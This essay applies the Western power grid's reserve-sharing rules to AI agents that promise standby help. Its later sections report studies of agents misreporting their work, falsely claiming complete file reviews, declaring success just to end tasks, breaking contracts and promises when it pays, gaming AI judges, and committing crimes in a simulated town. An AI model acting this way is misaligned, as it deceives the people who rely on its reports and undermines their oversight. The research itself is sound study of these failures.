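Computing has similar bottlenecks. Suppose a pool has forty idle processors in a distant data centre, and the shop's software needs two terabytes of data to run. A connection of one gigabit per second can move about 37 gigabytes in five minutes and would need almost four and a half hours to move all the data. The pool therefore can't keep a promise to have the shop running again within five minutes unless it already has a copy of the data. Permissions can also be a bottleneck, because a standby agent that isn't allowed to open the database can't take over the transfer. A provider should therefore state what it can deliver to a particular customer, which may be much less than what it owns.

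### The same capacity promised four times

Suppose an agent manages a pool of forty processors and promises all forty to each of four shops, on any night, within five minutes of a request. Each promise is feasible on its own, because the agent has the machines, can start them in time, and keeps a copy of each shop's data. A checker that looks at one reply at a time, like the one Tang and colleagues built, would pass all four. But together the promises come to 160 processors, so if two shops need help on the same night, one of them gets nothing.

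A set of promises is certain to be feasible only if the provider could never owe more at once than it can deliver. For example, a computing pool could safely promise the same processors to one shop on Mondays and another on Tuesdays. Checking this is a scheduling problem. In *Commitment Management Through Constraint Reification*, Chalmers, Preece and colleagues used scheduling methods to study agents that must decide whether to take on more work when their resources are already committed for certain periods.

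A provider can overcommit without meaning to. In the contract net protocol, a common way for agents to assign work, one agent announces a task, others bid for it, and the first picks a winner. An agent that bids for several tasks at once may leave resources idle if it reserves them when it bids, but if it waits until it has won, it may win more tasks than it can do. *The eager bidder problem* (Schillo, Fischer and Kray, 2001) gave this dilemma its name.

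Overcommitment isn't always bad for the customers either. If each shop's machines fail on 1% of nights, independently of the others, two or more shops will fail on the same night about once every four and a half years. When one shop's machines fail, there is only a 3% chance that another shop needs the pool too, so help would arrive at least 97% of the time, well above the 80% that the shop needs.

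But suppose some failures come from an outage that stops all four shops at once. The pool can then rescue only one, so each shop has a 25% chance of help. If we ignore the rare times when separate failures coincide, relying on the pool stays cheaper on average as long as such outages cause less than about 27% of a shop's failures. A shop can make this calculation only if it knows that three others hold the same promise. Hiding the overcommitment does more harm than the overcommitment itself, because a shop that believes the processors are reserved for it will keep too little protection of its own.

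### Reservations and registers

The simplest way to prevent overcommitment is to reserve capacity for each promise. Once the pool has promised its forty processors to one shop, it must turn the others away. But serving all four shops would then take 160 processors, as many as if each shop kept its own, so sharing would save nothing. Reservations make more sense for a shop that can't tolerate any risk, or for a single night when a shop is doing delicate work.

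A register of how much each provider has and everything it has promised would keep the saving, because a shop could see "160 promised, 40 available" before deciding how many of its own machines to give up. The Western Power Pool's computer does a similar job. Members continually send it their available reserve, the reserve in use and the largest loss they could suffer, and it sends each member its own obligation and the totals for the group and the zones. The pool's staff can see everyone's figures, but the computer does not send one member's figures to another.

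A provider could make promises without registering them, so shops would have to treat any unregistered promise as worthless. The register would also have to identify the capacity as well as the seller, since two pools might both be planning to rent the same spare machines from one cloud company. For takeovers, it isn't obvious what to register, because a standby agent, unlike a generator, can often run as four copies at once. The scarce resource may instead be the budget, or the usage limit on the owner's account with the model's supplier.

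All this would reduce privacy somewhat. Totals hide individual figures only if enough members contribute to them, and four of the pool's ten zones (Alberta, British Columbia, eastern Colorado and southern California) have a single member each, so the total for each of those zones is one operator's figure. If a register covered two shops, each could subtract its own promise from the total and learn the other's. Even with many shops, a rival could see the total jump by 40 on the day a new customer joined.

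This information is sensitive because a shop that appears in the register has probably given up some of its own backup, so an attacker who saw the entry would know which pool to disable first. The register could round its totals, or show only whether a provider has promised more than, for example, four times what it has. That threshold would have to be fixed, because a shop that could choose it could work out the total by trying different values. Whoever ran the register would still see everything, so competing shops would probably want an operator that sells neither processors nor anything the shops sell.

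## Checking that support is ready and was delivered

A register is only as accurate as the figures that providers enter in it. A pool can list forty processors when ten of them are broken, and a standby agent can report that it finished a transfer it abandoned halfway. A relying agent therefore has reason to check the support before it gives up its own protection, while the support is on standby, and after a call. The first two checks are harder than the third. Meters don't record unused reserve, so the relying agent has to take the provider's word for part of its readiness, while delivery has effects that other parties can measure.

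### Before relying on others

The real-time market that most western operators have joined lets them buy power from one another at short notice. An operator could start an hour with too little power of its own and count on its neighbours for the rest. To guard against this, CAISO, the California grid operator that runs the market, tests each operator's area before every hour. One part of the test checks whether the area has enough capacity to manage without the others, and another checks whether it can change its output fast enough. The test runs 75, 55 and 40 minutes before the hour, and the last result is binding. If an area fails either part, the market limits its transfers with the other areas.

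Failures are rare, according to CAISO's *Western Energy Imbalance Market Resource Sufficiency Evaluation Metrics Report covering Q1 2026* (2026). The area that failed most often, in the desert south-west, could not have raised its output fast enough in 1.4% of quarter-hours, or about 30 hours in three months. Every other area failed each test less than 1% of the time. More failures came from a lack of speed than from a lack of capacity. Limiting imports to an area that is already short of power can worsen the shortage, so the market also lets areas opt in to extra "assistance" transfers. Four of the seven areas that had opted in failed the test at least once and gained access to power that the limits would otherwise have blocked.

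The five companies with transfer agents could copy the order of this test, in which each party first shows that it can do its own work. A standby that is behind on its own transfer at six in the evening probably won't have time for another at midnight. The companies could test at noon, six and ten, and count only the standbys that pass at ten.

Agents would also want to know what kind of agent they are counting on. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes a certificate that ties an agent's identity to its model and tools. The issuer lists each tool with its version, permissions and a fingerprint of its code, then computes one fingerprint, called a hash, for the whole list. When the agent later requests access, a verifier recomputes the hash from the agent's current tools. If the agent has gained, lost or altered a tool, the hashes differ and the verifier refuses access.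 The check takes about a tenth of a millisecond. A slower version, at about 14 milliseconds, lets an agent prove that it has a particular tool without revealing the rest of the list, which should suit companies that compete with each other.

Such a certificate would show that a standby had lost its database tool since making its promise, but not that it had run out of budget. It can also miss changes inside a closed-source tool, because the hash of such a tool covers only its public description.

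The certificate also names a model, but the provider might quietly run a cheaper one. Zhou proposes detecting this by replay. A verifier runs recorded inputs through the declared model with the same settings and compares the outputs. If a substitute gives a visibly different answer on a share d of inputs, it passes n independent checks with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. After 50 passed checks, the verifier can be 99% confident that d is below about 9%, because a substitute with a higher d would have had less than a 1% chance of passing them all. After 200, the upper limit on d falls to 2.3%.

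This calculation assumes that the replayed inputs are a random sample of what the agent will face. If one input in a thousand is a request to take over a broken transfer, 50 random inputs will probably include none, and every such request could fall in the 9%. Replay also requires a model that gives nearly the same answer each time it receives the same input. Zhou compared repeated outputs from nine models on a scale where 1 means identical. Scores ranged from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. With a model like Kimi K2.5, a verifier could hardly tell substitution from ordinary variation. If a standby passes part of the job to an agent that nobody can replay, checks on agents further down the chain show only that they processed that agent's output correctly, not that the output was correct.

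### While support is on standby

A check at ten in the evening can be out of date by midnight, so members of the Western Power Pool's group send its computer a continuous stream of data. The stream includes a "heartbeat", a number that keeps changing as long as the link works. The computer reads the number every 10 seconds. If it hasn't changed for 60 seconds, the computer treats the member as able to take part only by manual action, until the number starts changing again. It doesn't treat the member's reserve as lost, which seems right because a broken data link is little evidence of the state of a power station.

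The stream mixes figures that the member works out for itself with readings of physical quantities.

| Data from a member | Where it comes from | Closest equivalent for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Available reserve | The member's own calculation | A pool's statement that forty processors are free |
| Reserve already in use | The member's own report | A standby's list of its current jobs |
| Able or unable to help | A flag that the member sets by hand | A standby's status message |
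| Heartbeat | The member's control system | A counter that a standby keeps sending |
| Power exchanged with neighbours | Meters on the connecting lines | The shop's own count of processors at work for it |

A member could exaggerate its available reserve for months without anyone noticing. Misstating the power it exchanges would be much harder, because the operator at the other end of each line can meter the same flow. The grid's frequency provides a further check that doesn't depend on the member's data, since losing a power station lowers the frequency everywhere and other operators can measure the drop themselves. Agents share no such quantity, so when a standby agent fails, nothing changes for anyone else until somebody needs it.

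A relying agent also learns less from a simple heartbeat than the pool's computer does, because an ordinary program can keep sending a counter long after the model behind it has lost access to the database. A better heartbeat would take the same route as the real work. For example, every few minutes the standby could read the last completed record and return a short code computed from it. A correct code would show that the access key, the connection and the database tool all work, but not that the standby can decide which of two conflicting addresses is right.

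Only a trial can show that support is ready. Western Power Pool rules provide for notifying every member of a test with a flag, and a real request ends the test. Announcing tests probably works for this group because real calls come often enough to show which members perform. A standby agent may wait months for a real call, so the relying agent has to make test calls. It should make them without notice, because a computing pool that knows the time of a test can clear forty processors for that hour without keeping them available otherwise.

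The formula for replay also gives the number of tests needed. The shop with a $20 backup needed help to arrive more than 80% of the time. If the true rate were 80% or lower, the pool would pass all 21 independent tests less than 1% of the time, so 21 passes would make the shop 99% confident that the rate is above 80%. At an invented price of $5 a test, the tests cost $105, which the shop recovers after six nights without its own backup.

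Such tests still reveal little about an outage that stops both the shop and the pool, and they can also miss overcommitment. A pool that has promised the same forty processors to four shops will pass every test if the shops test one at a time. At least two shops would have to test at the same time to expose the problem.

Testing a takeover is more awkward than testing processors, because a standby that starts work on the live database could damage it. The test has to use a copy with roughly as many records as the original and some realistic errors. If the copy looks artificial, the agent may recognise the test, and the result will then be weaker evidence of how it would behave in a real failure.

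### Scoring a delivery

Once a provider has received a request for support, the grid's method no longer depends on what the provider says. The pool scores each member by its area control error. Leaving out some corrections, this is the power the member sends to its neighbours minus the power it is scheduled to send, adjusted for frequency. When a member receives a request for 111 MW, its control system immediately adds 111 MW to the schedule. Ignoring frequency, its error drops from zero to −111 MW and returns to zero only when the extra power flows out. If the member delivers only 80 MW, the error stays at −31 MW.

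A provider earns 50% if its error returns to the target within ten minutes of the request, even for a single reading. The target is the lower of zero and the error's average over the 16 seconds before the request. The provider earns another 10% for each minute, up to five, in which its average error stays close to the target during the first fifteen minutes. A provider that recovers in nine minutes but stays close to the target for only three scores 80%. The additional minutes count because a generator that reached the target only briefly would be of little use.

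The group scores requesters in a similar way, giving them fifteen minutes to recover. If a member requests help more than four minutes after the loss, the group takes 10% off its score for each additional minute.

This method measures only the result for the neighbours, so the member gets a full score without starting a generator if customers happen to switch off 111 MW of equipment at the right moment. The method is also strict about amounts. The member that sent 80 of its 111 MW would score zero if the permitted deviation were 10 MW.

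The pool averages a member's scores for the quarter if the member has taken part in at least ten events. Otherwise, it carries those events over to the next quarter. An average below 95% counts as a failed quarter, which can lead to penalties. A member that ignores one call in ten averages 90% and fails, but a member that ignores one in twenty averages exactly 95% and passes. Each event has the same weight, so missing a request for 400 MW lowers the average by as much as missing a request for 5 MW.

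An online shop could score a pool of processors in much the same way, with half the marks for running the shop's software within five minutes and half for keeping it running. But a standby that gets one real call a year would take ten years to reach ten events, so most of the score would have to come from test calls. The shop should probably give real calls more weight than tests, since they happen under the conditions it cares about. It should also give larger calls more weight than the pool does.

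### Reports of unfinished work

In a takeover, the relying agent may have little evidence except the standby's final message, and research suggests that such messages are often wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim about the work in 37% of them. In one case from the paper's wider collection, an agent changed some code and said that the missing database tables would now exist. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's routine discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. The agent had edited the code, so a quick look at the changes would have seemed to confirm its report.

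A report with one unsupported claim can still describe a successful job, so the 37% doesn't measure how often the work failed. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring that in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave twelve models five tasks that each required reviewing a set of files, all small enough for the models to read. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though reading a single line counted as opening it. In 80.4% of those runs, or more than half of all runs, the agent's report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap.

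Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. Agents covered more files when they were required to delegate work to sub-agents, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. These rates may not apply to newer models or to database transfers, but they are high enough that an agent's "transfer complete" message shouldn't count as evidence that the transfer is complete.

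Admissions of failure seem much more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents that build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with records of what they had done. The records contradicted nine of the reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. A relying agent can therefore act on an admission at once and save its checks for claims of success. However, these numbers are small, and admissions could become less reliable if agents learned that reporting a failure gets them out of work.

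An agent can make a false report without lying. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) describes agents that move around and handle objects, and that sometimes reported success after making no progress. They may have misjudged the situation, or they may have reported success just to end the task. Either way, the relying agent gets no help, but a penalty is less likely to prevent misjudgements than reports made just to end the task.

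The remedy is to compare the agent's report with a record that the agent didn't write. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) distinguishes an agent's stated plan, its final report, and the log of its tool calls, which the software around the model records automatically. The log is more like a meter reading than a self-reported figure. But when the standby agent belongs to another company, that company also controls the log and could alter it.

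Zhou proposes a ledger that both parties sign. Each entry contains the agents' identities and hashes of what one sent and the other received, and it is linked to the previous entry so that neither side can change an old entry unnoticed. The ledger would settle a dispute about whether the shop called at 02:10 or 02:40, but not about whether the transfer is complete, because the standby can sign a false statement. The best evidence of completion is the record, in the database on the relying agent's own side, of what the standby wrote to it.

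### What a proof can guarantee

All these checks find failures after they happen, or estimate how likely they are. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a system meant to make some breaches impossible. The parties write their contract in a formal language, and the agent works inside an isolated system called the Airlock, which holds whatever the contract protects. The agent can act only through the Airlock's tools, and must submit a mathematical proof with every tool call that the call complies with the contract. The Airlock blocks any call whose proof doesn't check. In the paper's main example, a travel agency's agent may send a client's passport only to the consulate. If a malicious email contains instructions to send the passport elsewhere, no valid proof exists for that call, so the Airlock blocks it.

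Let C be the contract's constraints, which any state of the system either satisfies or breaks. Each tool has a model D of what can happen during a call, including outside events such as a change in prices. A call with input i, made in state s, is admissible if it meets two conditions:

- D(i, s, s′) holds for at least one state s′;
- C(s′) holds for every state s′ for which D(i, s, s′) holds.

The first condition excludes calls that the model doesn't cover, which would otherwise trivially satisfy the second. The agent may not see the whole state, so its proof must hold for every permitted state consistent with what it sees. The proof must also account for changes between the agent's last view and the call.

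The main theorem concerns any contract that starts. It guarantees that C holds at every instant until the contract closes, whatever the agent requests and whatever proofs it offers. It rests on four assumptions:

- the proof checker accepts only valid proofs;
- the models cover everything that can really happen while a tool runs;
- the Airlock's own control routine starts the contract only in a state that satisfies C, and preserves C between calls;
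- the Airlock runs as specified.

None of these concerns the agent's motives, so the guarantee covers a malicious agent as well as a confused one. However, the theorem is about the state as the tools report it. To conclude that the outside world is safe, the parties must also assume that those reports stay true and that the constraints are enough to protect what the parties care about. They also need the agent to be properly isolated, since otherwise the models would have to cover anything it might do without going through the Airlock.

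Suppose the online shop and the pool sign a contract that forbids the pool's agent from renting the shop's forty processors to anyone else. The agent can't prove that such a rental respects the contract, so the Airlock blocks it. This is a stronger safeguard against double booking than any number of tests, as long as every rental of those processors goes through the Airlock. Ciliberto and colleagues develop their method for one agent under one contract. If the pool's owner ran a second rental agent elsewhere, that agent could still rent the processors to someone else.

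Suppose the contract instead requires forty processors to be ready at all times. A power cut could break this constraint without any action by the agent. If the models include power cuts, the control routine can't guarantee C even by waiting, so the third assumption fails and the Airlock rejects the contract at the start. If the models leave power cuts out, the second assumption is false, and the theorem doesn't apply to a night with a power cut. Either way, a proof doesn't ensure that the processors will be available. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that an admissible call may not finish or succeed, and they warn that "reported availability is not a reservation". An agent can also satisfy a contract that contains only prohibitions by doing nothing.

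The method can still make payment depend on delivery. In the travel example, the Airlock holds €300. It releases the money to the agency once the agent proves that it has arranged the trip, and otherwise returns it to the client. Under a similar contract, the shop wouldn't pay for help that never came, and the pool wouldn't need the shop's approval to be paid. But a refunded fee would cover very little of a $10,000 loss.

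### Judging disputed work

Delivery can be disputed even when it is measured in megawatts. If the amount requested keeps changing while a member responds, a low score may be a poor measure of the member's performance. The pool's staff flag such events and drop the ones that don't affect whether anyone passes the quarter. A committee of member operators decides the rest, and a member can argue its case there. The committee knows the work, but some of its members may have been short of power because of the event they are judging.

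Disputes about a takeover will be more common, because a standby can move every record and still resolve many conflicts badly. The parties can start with checks that need no judgement, such as whether the number of records matches. They can then inspect a random sample, though somebody still has to decide what counts as an error. If one record in a hundred is wrong, a sample of about 460 will include at least one error 99% of the time, however large the transfer is.

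In the system Ciliberto and colleagues describe, the parties appoint an "expert" when they sign, which may be a particular model with a fixed prompt, and agree to treat its verdict as the truth. The system records each verdict so that nobody can ask again in the hope of a better one. This settles disputes quickly, but the verdict can still be wrong. A provider that knows the model and the prompt can also tailor its answers to get a favorable verdict. Yang and colleagues point to earlier work in which confident closing language swayed AI judges, and to a simulator that learned to insert assurances of success into its output, which raised its scores without making it more accurate. An expert should therefore judge the transferred records directly, preferably without seeing the standby's description of them.

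An expert also needs to know what to look for. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares a report with the log of the work, using a list of typical false claims. It scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to honest and false reports. The model behind it scored about 80% when given the same log but only a general request to find unfaithful claims.

### Who checks the checker

A checker can miss failures or raise false alarms, and the relying agent should know the rate of each. The program that Tang and colleagues used to find empty promises caught 92% of the failures that human readers identified, but only 69% of the replies it flagged were failures in the readers' view. That may be good enough for research, where researchers can correct for occasional false alarms. But if each flag led to a penalty, about three in ten penalties in that sample would have fallen on an agent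 that had done nothing wrong. The companies could measure these rates themselves by mixing some transfers with known errors and some without errors into the checker's work.

On the grid, members also check the pool's computer that checks them. Each member is supposed to review the reserve obligation the computer sends it and report any figure that looks wrong. The computer also sends out its own heartbeat signal. If the signal stops for ten minutes, a member should ask a neighbour whether it has lost the signal too before contacting the pool's staff.

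Outside scrutiny matters when the organization that runs a test also takes it. CAISO runs the western market's test and is one of the areas that take it. Its market monitoring department reports that the test omits the demand of certain water pumps in CAISO's area, although the real-time market has to serve them. This can help CAISO pass during an energy emergency, as happened in July 2023. The department continues to recommend that CAISO and others consider including the pumps. The omission may well be innocent, but the other areas can object to it only because CAISO publishes the finding.

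The agent checking a provider's work may be another copy of the provider's model, so it may make the same mistakes. Suppose a standby misreads conflicting addresses in 2% of records. A checker that independently misses one error in ten would leave mistakes in 0.2% of records, but a checker that misreads the same addresses in the same way would approve every error and leave the full 2%. A checker built on another company's model should help, but perhaps less than expected, since different models may share some errors.

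Smyth and colleagues faced this problem too when they had a Claude model judge the reports of several models, including other Claude models. They limited the risk by having an ordinary program work out from the transcripts which files each agent had opened, so the judge only had to decide whether the report was honest about the gap. A relying agent can divide the work in the same way, using simple programs for everything that can be counted and a model only for the rest.

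If the standby and the checker share a model and run it on the same supplier's service, an outage can also stop both at once. The relying agent should therefore treat a missing verdict as a failed check.

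## Penalties, exclusion and the freedom to leave

Checks deter a provider from breaking a promise only if it loses something when it is caught. This section concerns providers that could help but would rather not. Tang and colleagues distinguish this case from empty commitments, where help was never possible. A group can fine or expel an unwilling provider, but members usually join by choice, so a group that punishes too harshly may lose members it needs.

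### When keeping a promise pays

A self-interested provider will keep its promise if

cost of helping ≤ chance of detection × (collectable penalty + value of continued membership)

The cost includes whatever the provider gives up, such as a customer who would have paid more. The formula assumes that the group expels any provider it catches.

Suppose a computing pool has promised help that would cost it 100, the group detects half of all failures, and a pool that is caught loses its membership, worth 80. Without a penalty, breaking the promise costs the pool only 40 on average, so the pool will break it. The penalty has to be at least 120, because 0.5 × (120 + 80) = 100. If the pool owns only 60, its average loss can't exceed 70, so even a contractual fine of 1,000 won't change its decision.

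Better detection helps more than a larger fine because it also makes expulsion more likely. If the group caught every failure, a penalty of 20 would be enough. False alarms raise the penalty needed. If the group wrongly convicts 10% of providers that did help, the pool risks punishment even when it keeps its promise. Breaking the promise then raises that risk only from 10% to 50%, so the penalty has to be 170.

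### Help fails first when it costs most

Economists have studied mutual insurance that nobody can enforce, such as the help that village households give each other after a bad harvest. *Reciprocity without Commitment* (Coate and Ravallion, 1993) models two households in such an arrangement. A refusal to help ends the arrangement for good, so each household helps only if it would give up less by helping today than it would lose by ending the arrangement.

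Let v be what a member gains from the arrangement in an average month, and let δ be the weight it gives to the next month, which is lower if the member is impatient or the arrangement may end. Staying is then worth

v(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = vδ/(1 − δ)

With v = 10 and δ = 8/9, staying is worth 80. If everyone notices a refusal and there is no fine, the member will help as long as helping costs no more than 80. A computing pool would help in a quiet month, when its processors would otherwise earn 30, and refuse in a busy month, when they could earn 100. The value of staying changes little from month to month, but the cost of helping can change a lot, so promises tend to fail when processors are scarce, which is also when the shop would have to pay most for a replacement. A long record of promises kept in quiet months is therefore weak evidence that the pool will help in a busy one.

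The problem is self-reinforcing, because part of the value of staying is the help a member expects in its own bad months. If it expects the others to refuse when processors are scarce, staying is worth less to it, so it will refuse sooner too.

Grid operators face the same temptation. In the earlier example, a member received $62.50 per megawatt-hour for helping. If it could sell the power for $70 instead, it would lose about $830 in revenue by delivering 111 MW for an hour. At $500, it would lose about $48,600.

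Coate and Ravallion's model allows for smaller transfers when a full one would cost too much. If the pool's cost rises in proportion to the help it gives, it would supply 32 of its 40 processors in the busy month, at a cost of 80. A shop is better off knowing this in advance than relying on all 40 and getting none. Kocherlakota showed in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* (1996) that a group can also repay a reluctant helper later. If the others promise the pool future favours worth another 20, staying is worth 100 and the pool delivers everything. However, the others must find it worthwhile to keep that promise. Ligon, Thomas and Worrall tested a model of this kind on data from three Indian villages in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (2002). The model explained how households' consumption responded to changes in their income, but not how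 consumption was distributed among households.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) proves a related result for games in general. Self-interested players can sustain an outcome that is better for all of them if they are likely enough to deal with each other again, although everyone always refusing is also stable. An AI agent that exists for a single job doesn't expect to deal with anyone again, so its own membership is worth almost nothing to it. Any deterrent has to come from a penalty or from an owner who will be around longer.

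### The Western Power Pool's ladder

The Western Power Pool moves a member of its reserve-sharing group up one level for each quarter in which the member's average score is below 95%.

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The member gets a letter, presents a corrective plan with dates to the committee, and names an executive to notify if it reaches level 2 |
| 2 | The executive gets a letter, and the member presents another plan |
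| 3 | As at level 2, with a warning that another failure will bring a larger reserve obligation |
| 4 | The member must hold more reserve and has less access to help for a quarter; another failed quarter triggers a vote on removing it |

At level 4, a member must hold 150% of its usual reserve obligation, or enough to cover its own largest possible loss if that is less. It can ask for help only after losing more than the amount it must hold, but must still help the others. A member that normally owes 200 MW would have to hold 300 MW. At a hypothetical price of $5 per megawatt of reserve per hour, the extra 100 MW would cost about $1.1 million for the quarter. If the member's largest possible loss were 250 MW, it would have to hold 250 MW and could never qualify for help.

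The ladder's first weakness is its pass mark. A member that handles every other request perfectly can ignore one in twenty and still pass, so it can ignore the one that would cost it most to meet. By ignoring a request for 400 MW when power sells for $500, it could gain $175,000 in an hour without its score triggering a penalty.

The other weakness is delay. Staff assess each quarter during the next one, and any new level takes effect the quarter after that. A member that fails every quarter from January reaches level 1 in July, but doesn't reach level 4, where it must hold more reserve, until the following April, its sixth quarter. A member with only five events a quarter wouldn't reach level 4 until its tenth quarter, because the group waits for ten events before judging it. Each passed quarter takes a member down one level, so one that fails every other quarter never gets past level 1.

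The mild early steps make sense if most failures come from faulty equipment or badly tuned controls, which a corrective plan can fix. They are less suitable for a member that fails on purpose.

### The group answers for its members

NERC's reserve standard, *BAL-002-3*, makes the reserve-sharing group responsible for recovering from a large loss. A member is individually responsible only while it is not active in the group. The group breaches the standard if it doesn't achieve the required recovery in time, and the breach counts as severe if the group achieves less than 70% of that recovery. Members don't report their compliance individually.

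If one member sends nothing and the others make up the difference, the group complies and the regulator may never learn of the failure. If the group falls short, all members share responsibility, including those that delivered. If they divided the cost of a breach in proportion to size, a member with a 10% share would bear only a tenth of the cost of its own failure, which is a weak deterrent. The others would bear the remaining nine tenths, so they have good reason to run their own penalty system.

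The standard also makes expulsion expensive. If expelled, a member that owes the group 200 MW but could lose 700 MW would have to cover all 700 MW alone. At $5 per megawatt per hour, the extra 500 MW would cost almost $22 million a year. Even a 1% chance of paying that for one year outweighs the $175,000 from ignoring the request. This is probably why penalties that escalate so slowly can work, although a member that ignores only one request in twenty runs no risk of expulsion.

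The standard excuses a group from full recovery if a member is in a declared energy emergency and has already used so much reserve that it couldn't cover its largest loss. To qualify, the member must have told its reliability coordinator about both conditions and given it a recovery plan with a target time. Agents could adopt this rule. If a standby reports a problem and its expected recovery time during the failure, rather than the next morning, the relying agent has time to look elsewhere.

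A marketplace for AI agents could also take collective responsibility for its members' failures. A shop could then claim against the marketplace when help didn't arrive, without proving which agent was at fault. The marketplace would have to recover the money from its members, and would probably check them more carefully before admitting them.

### Members who can leave

A penalty that deters shirking can also drive out honest members. Suppose membership is worth 10 a month to each member and the penalty is 120. If bad luck or faulty checks lead to an honest member being penalized in 10% of months, it loses 12 a month on average and is better off leaving, even if the group never expels anyone. Its departure leaves less capacity to share, which gives the others less reason to stay.

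The Western Resource Adequacy Program, also run by the Western Power Pool, has struggled with this conflict. It tries to ensure months ahead that the region will have enough capacity, whereas the reserve-sharing group deals with the minutes after a failure. Before each summer and winter, members must show that they have enough capacity, and those that fall short owe a charge. During the season, members with surplus power help those that are short.

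Work on the programme began in 2019, but it has yet to charge anyone. Members revised the transition plan in 2025, and the first binding season is the winter of 2027–28. Members that wanted to leave before then had to give notice by 31 October 2025. The two years' notice gives the others time to replace their capacity. Sexton (2025), in *WPP Notice to WRAP Resource Adequacy Participants Committee*, reported that sixteen members, with a combined peak demand of over 58,000 MW, would stay and six would leave: Calpine Energy Solutions, Eugene Water & Electric Board, NV Energy, PacifiCorp, Portland General Electric and Public Service Company of New Mexico. Those six had until September 2026 to rejoin in time for the first binding winter.

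The members that stayed wanted binding rules. Matt Hayes manages the programme at the Bonneville Power Administration, one of the sixteen. He said that full operation would give members access to all the help on offer and hold them accountable, "with true consequences". The access depends on the accountability, because a member has little reason to count on help from neighbours that can ignore their obligations without penalty.

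Sexton mentions "concerns" among the leavers but doesn't list them. The Western Power Pool's *Western Resource Adequacy Program Expedited Proposal* (2025) describes a change that members asked for in the same month. It would let them defer most of the charge for a shortage, because they may face charges while they are still adapting how they plan and buy capacity. So the leavers may have feared paying for shortages they couldn't fix in time, though some may have had different reasons.

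Under the proposal, a member that is short would pay 15% of the charge at once. What it owed in total would then depend on how soon it passed the test for the same season:

| Outcome | Share of charge owed in total | Rockies members |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the next year | 15% | 5% |
| Passes the year after | 40% | 20% |
| Passes in the third year | 70% | 50% |
| Does not pass by then, or leaves first | 100% | 100% |

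Members in the Rockies would get easier terms because they joined later and have had less time to prepare. Nobody would pay interest. The money would go to members that passed the original test and were still in the programme.

Deferral would weaken the deterrent. For a member that fixes its shortage within a year, a penalty of 120 becomes 18, so it might plan to be short for one winter. To prevent this, the proposal would require the member to attest that it had made commercially reasonable efforts to find capacity, including asking the market for offers and contacting other members, though effort is harder to check than capacity. The proposal also discourages members from leaving, because a member that leaves with deferred charges must pay them in full. If the programme can collect that debt, members may find it cheaper to stay and fix the shortage. The programme would also stop counting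 on the missing megawatts when it works out how much each member can share.

### Agents that break promises when it pays

Experiments suggest that language models often break agreements when there is no penalty. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested three frontier models on supply contracts that alternated between payment and delivery over eleven simulated weeks. The prompt told the models to maximise their own gain, and in the main test the other party was a program that kept the contract as long as the model did. The models broke the contract first in between 16% and 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. The highest rate was for GPT-5.6 Sol as the customer, which typically withheld the last payment after all the goods had arrived.

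The performance condition predicts this, since there was no fine and the relationship was about to end. In another game, Claude Opus 5 acted as the supplier and delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its costs. It then stopped, judging that it would lose less by giving up the payments than by performing. Contracts that were easier to keep did not lead to fewer breaches. The models behaved similarly when the contract was for AI hosting, which resembles the promise of standby processors.

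When the prompt told the models not to break the contract first, or told them they would deal with each other again, the breach rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the models also earned less. An owner who cares only about profit therefore has a reason to leave such instructions out, and an agent relying on the contract usually can't see another company's prompt.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in one-off games. The models departed from their announced action in 56.6% of cases. They took 73% of the chances to gain without harming the group, but only 38% of the chances to gain at its expense. Most models' written reasoning usually showed little sign that they had noticed breaking a promise. But the researchers chose the announcements, so the models may not have treated them as their own promises.

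In *When Agents Lie* (2026), by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, groups of five agents wrote their own announcements and played for ten rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 kept its word every time in one game and broke it 62% of the time in another. Llama 4 Maverick's rate of broken promises ranged from 10% to 99% across games. In the games with the most broken promises, more than 90% of the breaches appeared in the agents' private plans. Some breaches did no harm. In a game about sharing a restaurant bill, Llama agents announced expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones, which left everyone better off.

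A provider's record on one kind of task may therefore be a poor guide to its behavior on another. In the restaurant game, a group of Claude agents broke every promise in the first round but only 6% in the second, after seeing the results. A group of GPT-5.2 agents broke at least 90% in every round. In groups that mixed models, some models treated announcements as binding and others did not, and the resulting gap in earnings lasted all ten rounds.

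### Whether penalties change what agents do

Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways of getting six models to cooperate. On a scale where 0 means everyone acts selfishly and 100 means everyone cooperates, the average score was 7 without any mechanism. It rose to 59 when agents met the same partner repeatedly, but only to 23–32 when they changed partners and could see each other's records. With contracts that moved payments between agents according to what they did, it reached 80.

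Punishment by other agents has worked less well. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a game in which players contribute to a shared pot and can pay to punish one another. When punishment was available, people contributed about twelve tokens more in the last round, while language-model agents contributed slightly less.

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town of Grok agents that could steal from and attack one another. In one study, a single agent committed at least 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and the median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Offenders also targeted the agents that had reported them. This is weak evidence about agents in general, because the prompt had pushed the main offender towards crime. Software that blocked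 harmful actions before they took effect kept crime at zero, although two of the researchers had designed the protocol it was based on.

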